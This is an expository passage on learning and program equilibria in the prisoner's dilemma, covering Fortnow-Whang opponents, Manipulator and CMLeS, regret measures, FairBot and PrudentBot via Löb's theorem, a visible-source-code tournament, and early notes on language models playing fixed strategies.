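In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein suggest instead letting players leave a partner and find another. A player who has provoked Grim can then cooperate with someone else. But this changes the game, and how much a player loses by provoking a partner now depends on who else is available.

### A secret sequence

Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an n-state opponent that defects until the player makes a particular sequence of n − 1 moves, such as C, D, C, C, D. After that it cooperates for as long as the player defects. If the player cooperates, it goes back to defecting until the player repeats the sequence. The best response is to play the sequence once and then defect forever, which earns 5 a round from then on.

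A player who doesn't know the sequence can only keep trying. The opponent defects in every round until the right sequence comes up, so failed attempts don't show which sequence to try next. There are 2^(n−1) possible sequences, and in m rounds a player can complete at most m − n + 2 of them, one ending in each round from round n − 1 onwards. If n is more than 2, at least one sequence is therefore still untried after 2^(n−1) rounds, and an opponent that requires that sequence has defected in every round.

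| States | Length of sequence | Rounds for which the opponent can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 32 |
| 11 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 21 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 31 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

This opponent is connected, so Gilboa and Samet's theorem covers it, but no strategy can guarantee to find the sequence in fewer rounds than a number exponential in the sequence's length. Until the sequence is found, the opponent plays exactly like DefectBot. If it is DefectBot, searching only loses points. Even an efficient search through all sequences of a given length cooperates in half the rounds, so it scores an average of half a point per round less than always defecting.

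Fortnow and Whang show that the difficulty comes from the opponent's power to reward and punish. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. A player who can predict the opponent wins whichever side the opponent picks, so the opponent can't make later rounds more or less valuable. Each lost round also shows that a prediction was wrong. In this game an efficient program can learn to beat any finite automaton, and the number of rounds it needs grows only as a fixed power of the automaton's number of states.

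The results for the prisoner's dilemma get worse when the opponent can be any program that runs in polynomial time, which is the usual rough definition of an efficient program. No strategy is a best response to one such opponent. It gives the player a reward that grows the longer the player waits to collect it, but nothing during the wait. A player who waits forever gets nothing, and a player who collects could have gotten slightly more by waiting longer. This remains true after any opening moves, so an exploration period doesn't help.

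Another efficient opponent does have a best response, but no computer program can come close to it. This opponent works through a list of all possible programs, simulating each for longer and longer. If it finds that a program on the list would have made the same move as the player in a certain earlier round, it defects for about as many rounds as the match has lasted so far. A player that is itself a program is somewhere on the list, and the opponent checks every entry again and again, so these runs of defection keep recurring. With the payoffs Fortnow and Whang use, where the temptation is 4, they repeatedly pull the player's average down to 2.5 or less.

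A player that made the opposite of each listed program's move in the rounds that count would escape punishment and average 4. But that would require knowing which programs ever finish their calculations, and no program can work that out in general.

### Three requirements for a learner

Near-best play against every efficient program is therefore too much to ask. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the designer choose a target class of opponents and demand less against everyone else. They set three requirements, each to within a small margin ε:

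- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in the target class, the learner's average payoff is as high as a best response would earn.
- Compatibility: against its own copy, the learner earns as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- Safety: against any opponent whatever, the learner earns its security value, the most that a player can guarantee itself.

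The learner must meet these requirements with high probability after a reasonably short learning period. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee the security value of 1 by always defecting, and mutual cooperation satisfies the compatibility requirement.

If the target class contains only CooperateBot, DefectBot and Tit for Tat, the simple prober meets all three requirements. Tit for Tat fails against CooperateBot, and DefectBot fails against both Tit for Tat and a copy of itself. If Pavlov is added to the class, the prober also fails, falling short by one point per round.

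In 2004 Powers and Shoham had an algorithm only for stationary opponents, which choose their moves with the same probabilities in every round. The best response to all of those is to defect. Their next algorithm, Manipulator, is for opponents that remember the last k rounds. To keep out Grim, Powers and Shoham assume that these opponents either react only to the player's moves or have some chance of making either move after any history. Manipulator works roughly like this:

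1. It proposes a deal. It picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values, plays its own part, and punishes the opponent for not playing the other part. With mutual cooperation as the outcome, this is essentially Tit for Tat. It also varies its moves enough to see how the opponent reacts in different situations.
2. It counts the opponent's moves after each possible k-round history. If the counts fit a member of the target class, it calculates which repeating cycle of its own moves would earn the most, and plays that.
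3. If the counts don't fit but the opponent has accepted the deal, it keeps to the deal.
4. Otherwise it plays the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting.
5. If its average ever falls below the security value, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that value.

Powers and Shoham prove that Manipulator meets the three requirements. The training period depends on the number of possible k-round histories, which is 4^k in the prisoner's dilemma. For opponents that also react to their own moves, the training period also grows as their least likely move becomes rarer.

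In tests on many types of game, Manipulator had the best average score in nearly every type, and it scored higher against a copy of itself than any other algorithm did against its own copy. The prisoner's dilemma was one of the exceptions. Godfather, an algorithm that proposes a deal and sticks to it without learning, had a higher average there. It spent no time exploring, which made its proposal clearer, and it waited longer for the opponent to accept. This helped because many of the opponents were learning algorithms that could be persuaded. The tests counted only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds, so the scores leave out most of the points lost while learning.

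Manipulator requires its opponents' memory length as an input. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) presents CMLeS, an algorithm that needs only an upper limit on that length. It keeps a separate model of the opponent for each possible memory length and searches for the length beyond which the predictions stop improving. The learning time then depends mainly on the opponent's actual memory length and much less on the limit.

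In one test, CMLeS played a three-player prisoner's dilemma against two players that defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds and cooperated otherwise. CMLeS was given an upper limit of ten rounds on the opponents' memory, which allows about a billion different histories. It identified the true memory length after about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost optimally by round 16,000. When the opponents moved at random half the time, it needed about 30,000 rounds. An earlier algorithm that tries to visit every ten-round history was still exploring.

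In exchange, Chakraborty and Stone replace compatibility with a weaker requirement for CMLeS, that its copies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The version they present uses an equilibrium of the single round, so in the prisoner's dilemma its copies defect against each other. It also keeps defecting as long as the opponent seems to be another copy. It would therefore never cooperate with a suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection, and both would earn 1 a round instead of the 3 they could get by cooperating. Chakraborty and Stone exclude such cases from their guarantee, though they say one can set the algorithm to aim for any equilibrium of the repeated game.

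### Regret, with and without the opponent's reactions

Much of the research on learning in games judges players by external regret, which doesn't require a target class. A player's external regret is the total that the best single move, played every round, would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the player earned. A no-regret algorithm reduces the average regret per round to zero or less in the long run against any opponent.

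In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best move is to defect. Each time the player cooperates, its regret rises by 2 points if the opponent cooperated and by 1 if the opponent defected. Its average regret can go to zero only if it almost always defects. Tit for Tat will then almost always defect too, and the player earns about 1 point a round instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) explain in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that the no-regret standard was originally meant for large populations, where one player's moves hardly affect how others play later.

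Policy regret repairs the definition by asking what the player would have earned if it had followed another policy and the opponent had reacted to that. This is also how the earlier comparison of regret against four opponents worked. In a match of T rounds against Tit for Tat, the best policy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for a total of 3T + 2. The two kinds of regret then rank the naive strategies in opposite ways:

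| Player | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3T | 2T | 2 |
| DefectBot | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 2 |

Over 100 rounds, CooperateBot has an external regret of 200 and a policy regret of 2, and DefectBot has 0 and 198.

Earlier work on policy regret in games compared the player only with someone who repeats a single move, and it assumed that opponents hardly respond to recent moves. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the player with strategies that can react and change over time, and lets the opponent react to recent moves. It proves that no algorithm can keep this regret low in general. Keeping it low requires that the comparison strategy change slowly and that neither that strategy nor the opponent have a perfect memory.

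The proof about the opponent uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra moves. In the first round, the opponent uses one of them to announce whether it will copy the player's first move for the rest of the match or do the opposite. The player has to move before hearing the announcement, and the opponent picks whichever rule is more likely to make it defect. With a temptation payoff of 4, the player averages at most 2.5 per round from the second round on, while a player whose first move had led the opponent to cooperate would have earned at least 3 per round.

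From the third round on, this opponent needs to remember only its own last move, which it keeps repeating. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) likewise notes that opponents that see only the last few rounds can use their own moves as reminders of anything that happened earlier, so their memory has no real limit. Grim does this too, since each of its defections reminds it to defect again. The paper instead considers opponents that forget everything at regular intervals, like a series of temporary employees dealing with the same firm.

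Liu and colleagues assume that the opponent's memory fades. If two histories agree in the last L rounds, the probabilities of a given opponent move after them may differ only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, where γ is below 1. This rules out Tit for Tat, their own example of a strategy that external regret misjudges. For L = 0, the condition implies that any move the opponent ever makes must have a positive probability after every history, but Tit for Tat never defects right after the other player cooperates. Tit for Tat with a 1% error rate meets the condition only if γ is about 0.99 or higher.

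One of their algorithms reduces a simplified form of the regret, and its proof requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The opponent's chance of cooperating can then vary by no more than about 7 percentage points, whatever the player has done. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it follows that an extra cooperation loses at least one point and gains back at most about a third of a point in later rounds. DefectBot is therefore already a best response to every opponent that this guarantee covers.

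Another of their algorithms is more useful here because it works against opponents that remember a fixed number of rounds, always have some chance of making either move, and change their strategies slowly. Tit for Tat with occasional errors fits that description, and so do many of the opponents that Manipulator was built for. Liu and colleagues' experiments are less relevant because they use Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round.

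*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022), by Loftin and Oliehoek, gives a related negative result. It considers a class of adaptive partners that includes fictitious play, a simple learning rule that always makes the best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past moves. In some games with three or more moves per player, for any learner there is a partner in this class that keeps the learner's average payoff below what the best of a few fixed policies would have earned.

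### When the best response is to give in

A player who is sure to find the best response is predictable, and an opponent can exploit this. In some games the weaker player can "blackmail" the player with unlimited computing power, which is why Gilboa and Samet subtitled their paper *The Tyranny of the Weak*.

Suppose an automaton alternates between cooperation and defection as long as the player cooperates in every round. If the player defects, the automaton defects until the player has cooperated three times in a row. A player who always cooperates earns 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5, while the automaton averages 4. Defecting whenever the automaton cooperates earns one 5 followed by three 0s, an average of 1.25, and always defecting earns 1. So the best response is to always cooperate. The automaton needs only four states and is connected, so targeted optimality also requires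 constant cooperation. Extort-2 works on the same principle.

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, therefore add a constraint to the goal of low regret against several classes of opponents. No opponent should have an incentive to use an algorithm that limits theirs, LAFF, to a "fair" payoff or less. LAFF searches among sub-algorithms, each optimal for one class, and switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome if it finds evidence of exploitation.

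In the example, a learner who refuses to submit and always defects gets 1 point a round instead of 1.5, and the automaton gets 1 instead of 4. Whether refusing is worth losing half a point a round depends on where the opponent came from. If someone chose the automaton because they expected learners to submit, a reputation for refusing would lead them to choose differently. But the learner only loses points by refusing if the opponent is fixed and nobody else observes the play.

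The safety requirement can also encourage an opponent to press for more. Powers and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but a collision is the worst outcome for both. If a player is certain to secure its safe payoff, the opponent's best strategy is never to back down.

### Choosing the class

Someone has to choose the target class, much as a tournament organiser chooses the entrants. To the objection that opponents outside the class could exploit the learner, Powers and colleagues reply that cooperating may be in those opponents' interest, and that in hostile games the learner still has its security value. In the prisoner's dilemma, the security value is only 1, while mutual cooperation is worth 3.

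Specifying a class of possible opponents is still easier than specifying how common each one is. If a learner comes close to the best response against every member of the class, and the match is long enough, its designer doesn't need to know whether CooperateBots make up 1% or 50% of the population. But a larger class takes longer to learn. Opponents that remember four rounds can distinguish 256 histories, and matches in Axelrod's first tournament lasted only 200 rounds, so a learner couldn't test how such an opponent responds to every history. To decide what the learner should test first, the designer needs some idea of which opponents are common.

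The theorems also exclude unforgiving opponents, or don't count it as a failure when the learner provokes them, because otherwise no learner could meet the requirements. This is not evidence that such opponents are rare. One of them, Grim, was among the fourteen programs submitted to Axelrod's first tournament.

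## What changes when agents can read each other's source code?

In the repeated game, the only way to tell CooperateBot from Grim is to defect. A player that can read its opponent's program can work out how the opponent would respond to a defection without defecting.

In the source-code game, two programs read each other's code and then play a single round. The usual argument for defecting in a single round doesn't apply to choosing a program, because the opponent's move may depend on which program it reads. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program. Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium, but so are some pairs of programs that cooperate with each other.

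J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described the simplest cooperative example in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz later reproduced it. Barasz, Christiano and their co-authors call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each, and anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot earns at most 1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. But it is brittle, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes two copies defect against each other.

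A more flexible program might run the opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can prove statements about what programs do. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable.

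Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is hard to guess because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic that PA can prove "if PA can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a short version of the argument for FairBot, in which φ is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

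1. Suppose that PA can prove φ. Then it can prove, about each FairBot, that it cooperates.
2. Each FairBot's search for a proof would therefore succeed, so both would cooperate and φ would be true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, since it uses only the FairBots' code and basic facts about proofs. So PA proves "if PA can prove φ, then φ is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

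The surprising step is Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "if PA can prove ψ, then φ". Suppose PA can prove ψ. Then PA can also check that proof, so it can prove that ψ is provable. Together with ψ, this gives a proof of φ, and by the assumption in Löb's theorem, φ is then true. PA can therefore prove that if it can prove ψ, then φ. This statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA can prove ψ, and φ follows.

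The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates. Even if PA proved that both FairBots defect, it would still have to rule out that it also proves they cooperate. That would require PA to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code gives CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots that can search long enough proofs defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the one that shows two FairBots cooperate, with the moves swapped. The outcome of FairBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In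 their proof system, swapping the two moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

### Why PrudentBot tests its opponent against DefectBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. It earns 3 where it could have earned 5. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

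- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot. Against an opponent that passes, PrudentBot has only the first test left to apply, which is the same as FairBot's rule. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, by the same argument as before.

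PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom saying that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't rule this out on its own, but the extra axiom does. Without it, PrudentBot would not cooperate even with its own copy.

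Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot only if its move depends on how the opponent treats some third program. A modal agent is a program whose move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's play against it and against certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because its move depends on the exact text of the opponent's code.

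To see why, let X be such an agent. X's move can depend only on what is provable about whether its opponent cooperates with it. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X. If X provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates with X, and PA can prove that it does. Both opponents therefore provably cooperate with X, so X has to make the same move against each.

*Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post, describes a program that comes close to avoiding this result. The program uses a weak proof system and a strong one, and checks only how the opponent plays against it. If the weak system can prove that the opponent cooperates, the program defects. If only the strong system can prove it, the program cooperates. It exploits CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove, and cooperates with its own copy and with some versions of FairBot. But as a commenter noted, if the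 weak system is PA, the program and the ordinary FairBot defect against each other, as the theorem requires. The design also penalises opponents for being easy to understand, which seems undesirable in a game where cooperation depends on proofs.

PrudentBot's tests also miss some opponents that it could exploit. For example, a program that cooperates with everyone unless the opponent's code is exactly DefectBot's passes both tests. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with it and earns 3, although any program other than DefectBot would earn 5 by defecting against it.

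### Obstacles to a best program

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and its own copy, exploits CooperateBot, and is never exploited. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to calling it optimal in some sense.

As in the repeated game, no program is a best response to every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't solve this problem. If two modal agents ever play differently against a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other, so neither can dominate. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which correctly defects against DefectBot.

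JustBot shows a problem with restricting the opponents this way. It cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't tell it apart from FairBot. But a very simple non-modal program can exploit it by cooperating only with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. JustBot still rates as highly as FairBot under any definition of optimality that considers only modal opponents.

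The other obstacle is that each modal agent can reason only to a limited depth. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each number K there is a program called WaitFairBot that cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent will. Its definition ensures that PA+K can't prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, so the opponent needs a stronger system to prove it. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, and both then earn 1. CooperateBot still cooperates with WaitFairBot, because it doesn't need a proof.

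Barasz and colleagues stress that they haven't ruled out a useful definition of optimality. They suggest PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one is likely to meet. There will always be players whose moves don't depend on any prediction, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and others whose moves depend on predictions in a sensible way, like FairBot and PrudentBot. But they don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, and they wonder whether anyone can make this reasoning precise.

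### Letting payoffs set the shares

A comment on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, proposed doing that by letting each program's share of the population follow its payoffs, as in the evolutionary models of the repeated game, starting with a population that includes CooperateBot, DefectBot and perhaps FairBot. TrollBots should then almost disappear from nearly any diverse starting population, and one could ignore programs that survive only in unstable populations.

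The payoffs follow from the programs' definitions. Each row shows what one program earns against the opponent in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| TrollBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates only with CooperateBot. It even defects against its own copy.

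PrudentBot does at least as well as DefectBot, FairBot and TrollBot against every opponent in the table. It doesn't dominate CooperateBot, which earns 3 against TrollBot where PrudentBot earns 1. Let c, d, f, p and t be the programs' shares, in the order of the columns. Then

w(PrudentBot) − w(FairBot) = 2c

w(PrudentBot) − w(TrollBot) = 2(c + f + p).

So PrudentBot outscores FairBot whenever there are any CooperateBots at all, and it always outscores TrollBot. Starting from equal shares, the population changes as follows (in per cent):

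| Generation | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 25.5 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 32.2 | 52.9 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 35.6 | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 36.2 | 63.5 | 0.1 |

The comment is right about TrollBots, at least for these five programs. TrollBots always die out when the starting population includes PrudentBots. But the CooperateBots also disappear, which ends PrudentBot's advantage. The population settles at about 64% PrudentBot and 36% FairBot, though a different starting population would have led to a different mixture. PrudentBots keep CooperateBots from returning, whereas in a population of only FairBots, CooperateBots earn as much as everyone else and can spread by chance.

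### Opponents that copy how one treats CooperateBot

Another commenter described a family of opponents that causes more trouble for PrudentBot. PsTitTatBot, short for "pseudo tit-for-tat", comes in levels, and level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent playing against the level below and copies the opponent's move. PsTitTatBot[1] therefore cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot and defects against the rest.

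| Program | Its payoff against PsTitTatBot[1] | PsTitTatBot[1]'s payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |
| TrollBot | 5 | 0 |
| PsTitTatBot[1] | 3 | 3 |

If m is the share of PsTitTatBot[1], PrudentBot's lead over FairBot becomes 2c − 2m, so it does better only if CooperateBots outnumber PsTitTatBot[1]s. Similarly, the prober in the repeated game beats Tit for Tat only if CooperateBots outnumber Grims. PrudentBot can identify a CooperateBot without provoking anyone, but other programs can read its code and work out that it would defect against a CooperateBot.

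PsTitTatBot[1] also improves TrollBot's prospects. PsTitTatBot[1] cooperates with TrollBot because TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but TrollBot defects against PsTitTatBot[1] and earns 5. TrollBot outscores FairBot whenever m is greater than f + p. TrollBots can therefore spread for a while, depending on the rest of the starting population. This can't last, because FairBot scores at least as well as PsTitTatBot[1] against all six programs, so PsTitTatBot[1] becomes rarer relative to FairBot.

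When all six programs start with equal shares, PrudentBot leads FairBot from generation 1 to generation 6. CooperateBot's share then falls below PsTitTatBot[1]'s, and FairBot regains some ground. PrudentBot ends up at about 52% and FairBot at about 48%, so selection alone hardly favours PrudentBot here.

PrudentBot and a PsTitTatBot of any level above 0 defect against each other because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Consider a program that defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with every PsTitTatBot above level 0. PsTitTatBot[1] would exploit it, so it would earn 0 there instead of PrudentBot's 1. But it would earn 3 instead of 1 against each level from 2 upwards. It would do better than PrudentBot overall if levels 2 and above are together more than half as common as level 1.

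One reply in the discussion was that CooperateBots occur naturally and PsTitTatBots don't, so defecting against all of them is acceptable. The cold virus example supports the claim that CooperateBots occur naturally. Barasz and colleagues say that almost anything that appears to pursue a goal, from viruses to governments, counts as a CooperateBot in some suitably constructed prisoner's dilemma. They add that if a virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it.

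The other half of the argument is less convincing. People designing opponents for a real tournament of this kind were first shown how to write PsTitTatBot[1].

### A tournament with visible source code

The LessWrong announcement *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* included a sample entry that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates. This entry is PsTitTatBot[1], written in a few lines of Scheme, the programming language the organiser chose.

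*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a tournament in which each of 21 entries played every other entry once. The top three all ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was biased towards defecting and scored 39 points.

Three entrants submitted CooperateBots and nobody submitted a DefectBot. One of the three had simulated many of the strategies people were discussing beforehand, and found that CooperateBot did fairly well because many of those strategies tested whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. Others argued afterwards that the organiser should have added one CooperateBot and one DefectBot.

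A single round against each opponent left a lot to chance. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the results:

| Entry | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy (random) | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT (random) | 36 | 32.5 |
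| rpglover64 (random) | 38 | 32.0 |
| The three CooperateBots | 24–28 | 26.1 each |

Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else, after waiting nine seconds. The delay could make an opponent that was simulating the program run out of time and score nothing. The program lost points by cooperating in those three matches, but Quinn hoped this would trick at least one other program into cooperating. The second-placed program was meant to mimic opponents that seriously examined its code, but in the original tournament it defected every time.

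The two best programs defected against nearly everyone. This makes sense in a field with so many naive players, because a program loses nothing by defecting against an opponent that doesn't look at its code. The result is little evidence of how FairBot or PrudentBot would have done. Several entrants wrote programs that simulated their opponents under a time limit, and one said he had expected many more such programs and more mutual cooperation. Some readers predicted that the random programs would do badly in a second tournament, since opponents could easily recognise them and defect.

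### Programs with limited time

FairBot as defined above may search forever, so it isn't a program anyone can run. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. This makes it harder to show that two FairBots cooperate, because a proof that they do must be short enough for them to find.

Critch shows that two copies do cooperate once k is large enough. He proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem that yields a single proof covering every k above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes about log k symbols, so the proof a FairBot needs grows much more slowly than the length it can search. The result also covers programs with different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches longer proofs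 when the opponent's code is longer.

The k needed for cooperation may be very large. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 possible texts of just 100 characters, so checking them one at a time is infeasible. Levine lists the size of this threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and finding the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues specified one proof system in detail and checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, including the cooperation of two bounded FairBots for large k.

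Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with suitable limits, but this is less settled for PrudentBot than for FairBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, remarks that the choice of which proofs to search matters more for PrudentBot and raises some open problems.

Programs can also use simulation instead of proofs. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of them meet, this can start a chain of simulations. Each simulated program has probability ε of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends after 1/ε steps on average, and every earlier program copies that cooperation. The drawback is that ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

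Cooperation is an equilibrium only if that probability is low enough. Oesterheld uses a temptation payoff of 4 and finds that ε can be as high as 2/3. With a temptation payoff of 5, the limit is 1/3. If ε is ½ in that case, an opponent that cooperates half the time gets cooperation three-quarters of the time and averages 3.125, more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating.

In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), each player chooses a list of numbers instead of code, and a continuous function turns both lists into probabilities of each move. A player's behaviour can still depend on the opponent's numbers, but standard optimisation methods can now adjust that behaviour gradually.

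### Do different cooperators recognise one another?

A programmer who wants to cooperate can choose from several designs, and cooperation would be fragile if each cooperated only with programs of the same design. Oesterheld compares FairBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot, and CIMCIC, a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

All four cooperate with one another if PrudentBot is adjusted. The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot is never certain to do so. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent do so with probability at least θ. If θ is no higher than 1 − ε, ε-grounded FairBot meets this requirement. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot defects too, except when it happens to cooperate unconditionally. CliqueBot remains incompatible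 with all four.

These results assume that programs can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when a program has only the probability of facing each possible opponent. Their version of FairBot cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be one that would provably cooperate with it. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may still defect.

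They also prove that partial information can be useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player likes. Then the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomness are the equilibria of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Testing a program from outside has this weakness, since someone can change what the program does on any input the tests leave out. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and when programs with higher payoffs became more common.

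Most of this later work is about which programs cooperate and how much they need to know or prove. It has not produced an accepted answer to Barasz and colleagues' question about a natural definition of optimality. One idea they left for others was to let a program reason about all possible opponents at once, for example by cooperating only with programs it can prove to be both cooperative and unexploitable.

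For some lists of opponents, however, no new definition is necessary. One example is the list of Oesterheld's four programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, when ε is at most 1/3. The adjusted PrudentBot earns 5 against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot and 3 against each of the others, and no program can earn more against any of them. It therefore has the highest possible score in every population of these six, whatever their shares. If the list also includes PsTitTatBot[1], no program can have the highest possible score in every population, because a program must defect against CooperateBot to earn 5 from it, and PsTitTatBot[1] cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

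## What do language models' results against fixed opponents show?

PrudentBot reads its opponent's program to find out how the opponent would treat DefectBot. Reading a large language model's billions of parameters doesn't show how it would treat cooperators and defectors, so researchers mostly use Axelrod's method and have the model play a repeated game against known strategies. Before each move, the model receives a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the record of the match. It replies with a move, often after writing out some reasoning.

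What counts as a good score depends on the list of opponents, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, used CooperateBot, DefectBot, Random and Tit for Tat, with ten-round matches and the usual payoffs. On that list, some familiar strategies would get these averages:

| Strategy | Points a round | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
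| CooperateBot | 1.88 | 100% |
| Tit for Tat | 2.27 | 66% |
| DefectBot | 2.60 | 0% |
| Prober | 2.71 | 41% |
| Best response to each opponent | 3.05 | 23% |

DefectBot outscores Tit for Tat because three of the four opponents are naive. If Grim replaced Random, Tit for Tat would lead with 2.48 and DefectBot would drop to 2.20, behind even CooperateBot. Most of these studies report the cooperation rate, which doesn't measure how well a player scores, since the best possible player against these opponents cooperates only with Tit for Tat.

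### Language models in a changing population

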